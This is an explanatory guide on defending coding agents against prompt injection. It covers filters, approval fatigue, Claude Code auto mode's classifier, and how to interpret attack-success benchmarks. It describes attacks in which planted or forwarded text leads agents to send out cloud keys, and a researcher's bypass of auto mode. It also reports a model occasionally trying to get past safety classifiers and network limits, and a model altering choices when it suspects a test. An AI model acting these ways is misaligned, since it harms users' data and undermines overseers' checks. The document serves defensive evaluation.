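A filter is a separate check on text that arrives during a task. It can be a classifier that reads the text, or a probe that reads the numbers inside the agent's model as the model processes the text. A simple probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results and raises an alert if the total passes a threshold. This is fast because the model computes those numbers anyway. Fernhill could run its own text classifier, but only the provider could run a probe on a rented model.

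A filter that checks only the developer's request would allow "fix the unresolved errors" and would never check the false error report that the agent opens later. Fernhill would need to filter the routes in its inventory, including error messages and the output of terminal commands.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a check of this kind examines files, web pages and the output of other tools. If a result looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the check passes it on with a warning to treat the text as suspect and keep to the user's request, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company prefers to inspect text before the agent receives it because the log of a successful attack may show only a normal, authorised request.

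#### Why most alerts can be false

Hostile documents are rare, so even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms. Suppose Fernhill's agent reads 10,000 documents in a month, five of them hostile. The filter detects 99% of hostile documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | about 5 | about 0 | 5 |
| Harmless | about 100 | about 9,895 | 9,995 |

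Fernhill gets about 105 alerts, and only five are real. In general:

share of alerts that are real = (h × d) ÷ (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

Here h is the share of documents that are hostile, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. With the figures above, about 4.7% of alerts are real. To raise that to half, Fernhill would need to reduce false alarms from one in 100 harmless documents to about one in 2,000. Catching the last 1% of hostile documents would hardly change the 4.7% figure.

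A supplier's test can hide this problem. If half the documents in the test are hostile, about 99% of the same filter's alerts will be correct. Fernhill should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate on ordinary project files and use its own traffic to work out how many alerts to expect. It should also treat the 99% detection rate with caution, because an attacker can keep rewriting a document until the filter misses it.

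How much a false alarm matters depends on what the filter does after raising it. If the filter adds a warning for the agent, 100 false alarms a month may hardly matter. If it stops the agent and calls a developer each time, the developer will find nothing wrong in about 95% of cases, and may well stop reading the alerts before a real one arrives.

### Asking a person

Approval comes later in the loop, after the model has requested an action. The harness waits until a person allows the action. In principle, this works against any kind of attack, because the person can compare the action with what they wanted. It also catches mistakes that involve no attacker.

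In practice, people approve nearly every request. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reported 97%. Most commands are probably safe, and a careful person would approve those too, so the high rates don't prove that users are careless.

An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command, changing only the displayed text so that nothing harmful would run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with people paying less attention as they review more requests.

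The testers worked in a practice environment, where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects. Developers may be more careful with their own code, or less careful, since they see such requests every day and the testers knew they were being evaluated.

People do seem to read some requests. When Claude Code presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual actions. Some of those rejections are presumably about style or approach rather than safety, but they show that users are willing to object when they have a real decision to make. Anthropic also found that experienced users let actions run automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more. Interrupting works only if they notice the problem in time, and a deletion may finish before anyone can stop it.

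Some commands are also hard to judge from the approval request. A user who approves "run the tests" may be approving hundreds of lines of somebody else's code. The setup command in the 0DIN demonstration would have looked just as ordinary.

#### Lists of allowed commands

Users can reduce the number of approval requests by listing commands that may run without approval. A narrow entry, such as one for a code formatter, adds little risk, but allowing any Python program removes most of the protection, because a Python program can delete files, open network connections or start other commands.

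Broad entries are common. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule for terminal commands by June 2026. It found that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval switched off entirely. A company that relies on its developers to approve commands should therefore check their settings to confirm that they still see approval requests.

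### How auto mode reviews commands

Auto mode replaces most human approvals with a classifier. Anthropic describes how an action passes through it:

1. **Some actions go straight through.** These include reading files, searching text, editing files inside the project folder and anything on a narrow list that the user has approved. Auto mode suspends broad entries, such as permission to run any Python program, because dangerous commands could otherwise skip the review.
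2. **A quick check covers the rest.** A language model answers yes or no to whether the harness should block the action. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
3. **A slower check reviews anything flagged.** The same model considers the action again and reasons about it before answering. This step removes most of the false alarms.
4. **The agent receives any refusal, with the reason.** It can look for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness turns to the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

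The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's requested actions, but not the results of tools or the agent's explanations. Hostile text on a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decisions. If an agent tries to upload a file of passwords to an unknown address, the classifier can block the upload without information about what prompted it. The separation isn't perfect, because a misled agent still writes the commands that the classifier reads.

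With this design, if an agent asks to cancel a job by number, the classifier can't tell whether the number came from a reliable list or the agent made it up. But in Anthropic's tests, showing the classifier the missing text made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

The table shows the error rates that Anthropic measured in March, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

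| | Quick check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 in real use | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed, from 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check cuts false alarms by a factor of about 20 but lets more of the dangerous actions through. If five actions in 10,000 were dangerous, the full system would catch about four of them and wrongly block about 40 others, compared with about 850 for the quick check alone. Blocking 40 safe actions is tolerable because a blocked agent can usually try another way.

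The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed change without intending it to overwrite the project's shared history.

Edits to files inside the project skip the classifier because a developer can review and undo them later. This leaves open the route through source files that Liu and colleagues identified.

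Anthropic monitored its own use of Opus 5 and found that the model occasionally tried to get past safety classifiers or network restrictions to finish a task. Anthropic reports that these attempts, together with rarer attempts to access a service improperly, made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Even that share could amount to many attempts at a company whose agents produce a great many outputs.

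### Anthropic's case for auto mode

Anthropic argues that auto mode should be compared with how people actually approve commands, and that it is safer by this standard. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. Testers had approved 800 of those, and they blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring both to approve would therefore have stopped 943 commands, barely more than auto mode alone.

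Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those that used manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% for auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users choose the mode. They may prefer manual approval when working on a live database, where there may also be more opportunities for serious harm. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, and a model graded them.

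Two outside companies tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and gave Anthropic some of those that succeeded. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and it also missed fewer of the attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Trajectory Labs found that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against the Claude models it tested in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded, on average, when the same models ran with no approval checks, so the models' own resistance explains most of the result, and the test shows little about how much auto mode adds.

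All this evidence comes from Anthropic or from companies it paid, and Anthropic benefits if users let its agent work for longer without interruption. The tester experiment is still persuasive on its main point, because the gap between 14% and 89% is too large for modest flaws in the study to explain. However, the experiment compares auto mode with approval by distracted people. Anthropic wrote in March that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

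In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got past auto mode in most of his attempts, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Rehberger said Anthropic replied that auto mode was working as designed and was a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and no guarantee of security.

That reply is consistent with the company's published advice. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends using the mode in isolated environments because the mode reduces risk but doesn't eliminate it, and the August announcement still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The reply is harder to reconcile with making auto mode the default on laptops, where the sandbox is off unless the owner enables it.

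An attack on auto mode has to get past two layers, the check on incoming text and the classifier on outgoing actions. If one missed 10% of attacks and the other 17%, and their errors were unrelated, both would miss only 1.7%. But an attacker will try to make both fail together, and planted text that resembles ordinary setup notes and leads to an ordinary-looking command may pass both for the same reason.

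Checks that rely on the user's wishes can also fail when the user unknowingly passes on an attacker's instructions, as Anthropic found in an exercise in February 2026. A researcher sent an employee a prompt that looked like a routine request from a colleague, and the employee gave it to Claude Code. The prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud keys to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, nothing marked it as suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access could reliably have stopped the theft. Auto mode is now meant to block some actions, including sending secrets outside the company, even when the user asks for them, but a classifier still has to recognise the action.

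Fernhill could let auto mode review ordinary commands inside a sandbox and require human approval only for a few serious actions, such as publishing a release, changing live bookings or widening the agent's permissions. A developer who gets two such requests a week is more likely to read them than one who gets 200 a day. Each request should describe the command's effect as well as the command itself, such as how many bookings a deletion would remove. The permission to carry out these actions should belong to a separate account that the agent can't use, so that the agent can't carry them out if the classifier approves them by mistake.

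## Measuring how often attacks succeed

Fernhill's agent now has a sandbox, a filter and a classifier between a stranger's text and the hotels' bookings. The company still doesn't know how often a planted instruction would get through. AI developers publish success rates for such attacks, but these depend heavily on the test. In a single document from September 2026, Anthropic reports rates from 0% to 91% for attacks on Claude Opus 5.

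### How a test works

A prompt-injection test has four parts. Fernhill could build one like this:

1. **An ordinary task.** A developer asks the agent to fix an error on the booking page.
2. **A place for hostile text.** The tester may write in one field of the error report and nowhere else.
3. **A forbidden action.** The agent must not send a fake key, which the tester has left on the machine, to an outside address.
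4. **An automatic check.** After each run, a program searches the proxy's log for the fake key and records a success if it finds one.

Testers call this combination a scenario, and they run it many times with different hostile texts. Fernhill should also run the task with no hostile text, because an agent that refused every task would have an attack success rate of zero. If the agent can't fix the error even without hostile text, a low attack success rate may only mean that it never reached the attack.

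A search through a log is hard to fool, but some outcomes need more judgement, such as whether the agent's final answer misled the user. Testers often leave that judgement to a second model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, warn that attacks can fool these graders too, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

Evaluators can measure the success rate by attempt or by scenario, counting a scenario as a success if at least one attempt on it works. Suppose Fernhill builds ten scenarios and makes 100 attempts on each. If 50 attempts succeed, all on the same scenario, the success rate is 5% by attempt and 10% by scenario. If those 50 successes are spread evenly across five scenarios, the rate is still 5% by attempt but 50% by scenario.

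The number of attempts matters because one success may be all an attacker needs. The attacker's skill also matters. The easiest test to pass replays a fixed list of known attacks, while a harder one uses an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and adjusts the attack after each failure. An attack success rate measured on a model alone doesn't apply to a product that adds filters to it.

### The Gray Swan competition

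Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, March 2026).

The coding scenarios used copies of real open-source projects and records of real coding sessions. Participants could write only where an attacker plausibly could, such as in a comment, a configuration file or a pull request description. They didn't know which model they were attacking.

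| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 37 of 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 13 of 37 |

The other 11 models were between these two. Attempts succeeded 4.82% of the time against agents using tools such as email, 3.13% against agents that control a computer through its screen, and 2.51% against coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest the coding scenarios may have looked more like the models' safety training.

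In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid it from the user in its final answer, so the reported success rates are lower than the rate of harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those. Fernhill would want to know both figures, because a deleted booking is lost even if the agent reports deleting it.

The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios (including four from a trial round) and on nine models. An attacker therefore has a reasonable chance of success without knowing exactly which model a company uses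 or what its set-up looks like.

In other respects, the participants had an easier task than real attackers. They saw the whole conversation before writing their text, knew the exact action they had to cause, and could see which tools the agent had already used. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn.

The rates average over beginners and experts, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results, so an expert's own rate could be well above 0.5%, even against Opus 4.5. The single-turn format also excluded attacks like those of Fu and colleagues, in which a hostile service keeps replying to the agent.

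### From one attempt to many

An earlier example gave an attacker 1,000 tries at a model that fails once in 1,000. The same calculation works for any number n of independent attempts that each have the same chance p of working:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 0.5%, the rate against Opus 4.5, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
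| 10 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 26% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

If five hostile documents a month reached Fernhill's agent, as in the earlier example of a filter, Fernhill would face sixty attempts a year.

The formula's assumptions rarely hold, though. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding against half of all set-ups and no chance against the other half. The average chance is still 0.5%, but after 200 attempts about 87% of the vulnerable set-ups have been compromised, which is 43% of all set-ups instead of 63%. In general, for the same average, the more the chance varies between set-ups, the fewer of them are compromised.

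Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how large this effect can be. The two are versions of one model with different safeguards. In the test, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. The "expected" column shows the result of applying the formula to Anthropic's rates per attempt. Probes, the safeguard described earlier, inspect text before the model acts on it.

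| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios expected to fall if attempts were independent | Scenarios that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 40 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 with probes | 2.05% | 39 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 40 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Opus 5 with probes | 0.39% | 22 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 18 of 40 | 7 of 40 |

If each attempt had an independent 9.26% chance of success, a scenario would have about a four in a billion chance of surviving 200 attempts, yet nine scenarios did. Shade's methods evidently worked often in some scenarios and never in others, and repeating a method doesn't help in a scenario it doesn't suit.

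An older result has the same pattern. Citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported that attacks on an agent controlling a screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 79% by the eighth attempt.

This is only partly reassuring for Fernhill, which has one set-up and doesn't know whether it resembles the 31 scenarios where an attack succeeded or the nine where none did. An attacker who learns from each failure can also do better than the formula predicts. The 63% is a useful warning that small success rates add up, but it isn't a forecast.

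### A stronger attacker on the same scenarios

Gray Swan later trained a stronger version of Shade, for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic reports results for both versions on the same 40 scenarios. Each cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | First attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on |
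|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31 | 56.87%, 38 | 12.80%, 36 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70%, 31 | 86.87%, 40 | 34.09%, 39 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 | 90.93%, 40 | 18.21%, 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 | 19.47%, 36 | 15.76%, 35 |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% because the attacker improved. Opus 5 looked more than three times as resistant as Fable 5.1 against the first attacker, but much less resistant than Fable 5.1 against the second. A buyer who relied on the first set of figures would have misjudged which model better resists a capable attacker.

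The probes cut successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but fully protected only two more scenarios. They would help a great deal against someone who gets one chance to plant text in a bug report, but hardly at all against someone who can make 200 attempts unnoticed. Probes are therefore more useful to a company that investigates their alerts and blocks the source after the first few failures.

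Anthropic considers the test with the stronger attacker a useful stress test, but much easier for the attacker than real conditions. Shade trained on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and is more likely to be detected after repeated attempts.

These are good reasons not to read 90.93% as the risk to an ordinary user. But attackers risk detection only when they try an attack on the victim, and they can first install the same coding agent on their own machine and practise for as long as they like. If the target is an open-source project, they can also copy its code, rules file and automated workflows to test the attack in something close to the real scenario. Gray Swan's transfer results suggest that an attack developed this way has a fair chance of working elsewhere.

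### Which model the test measured

Most of Fable 5.1's results in these coding tests came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 has classifiers that screen for dangerous requests about hacking or biology. When the hacking classifier is triggered, the product passes the request to Opus 4.8 to answer.

Planted instructions in code often look like hacking, so Opus 4.8 often answered in place of Fable 5.1. Against the first attacker, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the answers, and 9.77% of the attacks on it succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. Against the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was on Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 resisted all 2,826 attacks in the requests it answered itself.

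Fable 5.1 may well be very resistant, but it received only the attacks that the classifier routed to it. If the classifier sent the most blatant attacks to Opus 4.8, the rest were not a representative sample and may have been either weaker or subtler.

The combined figure is the right one for buyers, because users get the older model's answers too. In the first coding test, a classifier that Anthropic added to prevent misuse made the agent easier to hijack. Anthropic says the fallback to the older model caused almost the whole gap in that test between Fable 5.1 and the more resistant Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and that it is working on how its classifiers interact.

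The card also corrects an error in earlier cards. Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which Anthropic calls thinking, and users can switch this off on some models. Gray Swan found that its tests of Claude 5 models "without thinking" had used thinking because a default setting had changed.

The correction matters most for agents that control a screen. When Opus 5 was used this way, 0.18% of Shade's attempts succeeded with thinking on and 3.57% with it off, about 20 times as many. A company that had switched thinking off to save money would have been relying on a figure for a different configuration. Mislabelled settings are easy to miss in any test, including one that Fernhill runs itself.

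### Figures for other models

Gray Swan also turned attacks from its competitions into a fixed benchmark, which allows a rough comparison between developers. The version in the September card has 1,804 attacks and 37 scenarios. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
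| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most others were between 24% and 53%.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Gray Swan ran the Claude models with their ordinary classifiers but without probes, and tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had extra protection. Anthropic also leaves out models that participants had attacked in the competitions, since attacks tailored to a model make it look worse. This is fairer, but it means all the attacks on the remaining models were developed against other models.

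For Fable 5.1, coding was one of the safest settings in this benchmark, with an attack success rate of 0.3% after 15 attempts, compared with 4.1% for controlling a screen. Shade's results were the opposite, with 9.26% or 56.87% of attempts succeeding in coding and only 0.07% in screen control. The February card for Opus 4.6 reported no successful coding attacks. It would be unwise to conclude from any one of these tests that coding agents are safer or more dangerous than other agents.

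The German security company ctsd, in its article *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), gives failure rates against indirect injection of 8.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 4.8% for Opus 5. The second figure matches Opus 5's result after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, so both figures probably come from that benchmark. If so, Astra was slightly more resistant than Gemini 3.7 Flash.

OpenAI published newer figures in October, in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). According to 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, the two models scored 97.13% and 95.80% for resisting indirect prompt injection, which means about 2.9% and 4.2% of attacks succeeded.

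These numbers look close to Opus 5's 2.68% in coding, but they come from a different test with a different attacker. OpenAI used GPT-Red, which it trained to attack its other models, both to find their weaknesses and to train them to resist attacks. A model trained against an attacker should do well against it, so the score is weaker evidence of how well the model would resist an attacker that works differently.

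*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon in simulated office work. PromptArmor says it is the only benchmark known to have succeeded against that model. This could mean that Gemini 4 Carbon is unusually resistant, or that other benchmarks use outdated attacks.

Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). The card for the new models has its own section on prompt injection (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). If Fernhill chooses Fable 5.2, it should use that section rather than the September figures, which depend heavily on which requests Fable 5.1 handed to Opus 4.8.

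The November card also raises a doubt about testing in general. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during a broad audit of its behaviour. In 43% of the records, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the card offers little estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audit did not test prompt injection, but if a model is more careful when it suspects a test, the measured success rates of attacks will be too low. A model is most likely to recognise a test when the scenario is artificial.

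### Whether prompt injection is nearly solved

The most encouraging results come from agents that use a web browser. Anthropic tested 110 scenarios, with ten attempts on each. Without probes or auto mode, 2.09% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, across seven scenarios. With auto mode, none did. Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 also had no failures with auto mode, and Fable 5 had one, after a fallback to Opus 4.8. One could argue from these figures that Opus 5 and its safeguards have nearly solved prompt injection in browsers.

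The screen-control test supports that view to some extent. Shade had trained on the test's 14 scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, yet it succeeded against Opus 5 in only five of 2,800 attempts, all five in the same scenario. Models have improved since the days when a single sentence could redirect GPT-3.

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They chose attacks to suit each defence, using automated search, a model that learned from its successes and failures, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

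Spotlighting, the method described earlier of marking untrusted text, let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the rates were 2% and 96%. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Many of the successful attacks looked harmless, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked much ordinary text.

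On a selected set of scenarios and defences, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. A low success rate for an automated attacker such as Shade or GPT-Red therefore doesn't show that a determined person would rarely succeed.

Nasr and colleagues didn't test Opus 5 or auto mode. Their attackers had large computing budgets and could see the suspicion scores that some filters gave each attempt. The study tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Someone writing a false bug report may not be able to carry out an attack that needs thousands of attempts and access to a filter's scores. The 12 defences also all relied on a model to resist or recognise hostile text, so the results aren't evidence against a sandbox or a read-only account, which don't rely on a model in this way.

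The browser figures have a weakness. Professional testers developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic replayed them against the newer ones, so the testers couldn't adapt to Opus 5's defences or to auto mode. Anthropic warns in the card that fixed tests can create a false sense of security, citing Nasr and colleagues. Anthropic reports results for the stronger version of Shade only for coding, where it raised the rate of successful attacks on Opus 5 more than thirtyfold, so the low screen-control rate may also depend on how strong the attacker is.

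Auto mode has already had one such reversal. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that after the commissioned test with no successes, Johann Rehberger's attack worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time. Rehberger's sample was small, and he attacked a coding agent rather than the browser product. But his attack was realistic in that he was one person with a specific target.

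Opus 5 with auto mode appears to have nearly solved the problem of known attacks in browsers. This is useful because many attackers reuse published methods. But it hasn't been shown to withstand attackers who adapt to it, and the record of earlier defences gives good reason to expect that some will succeed. Fernhill could reasonably let such an agent browse the web inside a confined machine, but shouldn't give it access to the bookings on the basis of a zero attack success rate in tests.

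### What a buyer should ask for

A supplier that has tested its agent properly should be able to answer these questions:

| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Which product, version and settings did you test? | A different fallback model or thinking setting can change the result many times over |
| What share of attempts succeeded, and what share of scenarios fell? | Safeguards can greatly reduce one and barely change the other |
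| How many attempts did the attacker get? | A rate for one attempt may hide a high rate for 200 |
| Did the attacker adapt to this model with its safeguards on? | Replayed attacks mostly measure resistance to old methods |
| What are the results with safeguards off and on? | The difference shows how much depends on a filter that an attacker may evade |
| How many ordinary tasks did the agent complete in the same configuration? | An agent that does little work is easy to protect |
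| What are the raw counts? | Opus 5's 0.18% in screen control was five attempts, and chance could easily have made it two or ten |

Fernhill should also ask whether the test covered its own kind of work. A result for summarising web pages is weak evidence of how often attacks would succeed against an agent that reads error reports and runs commands. A supplier may have good reasons to keep its attack texts secret, but it can still describe the scenarios and the attacker.

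The company can then run a small test on a copy of its set-up, with fake keys and invented bookings. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Fifty failures in a row are therefore compatible with a success rate of 6%, and it takes about 600 to bring the limit down to 0.5%. The limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, so fifty versions of one text give much less evidence than fifty attacks based on different ideas.

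Fernhill's own developers are unlikely to be expert attackers, so their failure to break in would prove little. If the agent will have access to anything valuable, the company could hire specialists and tell them which defences it uses. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers this information because a real attacker may eventually work it out. The specialists should attack the whole system, including the sandbox and the database account, and report what they reached as well as how often the model followed their instructions. An attack that works on the agent 90% of the time but reaches only invented bookings is less serious than one that works once in 200 attempts and reaches real bookings.
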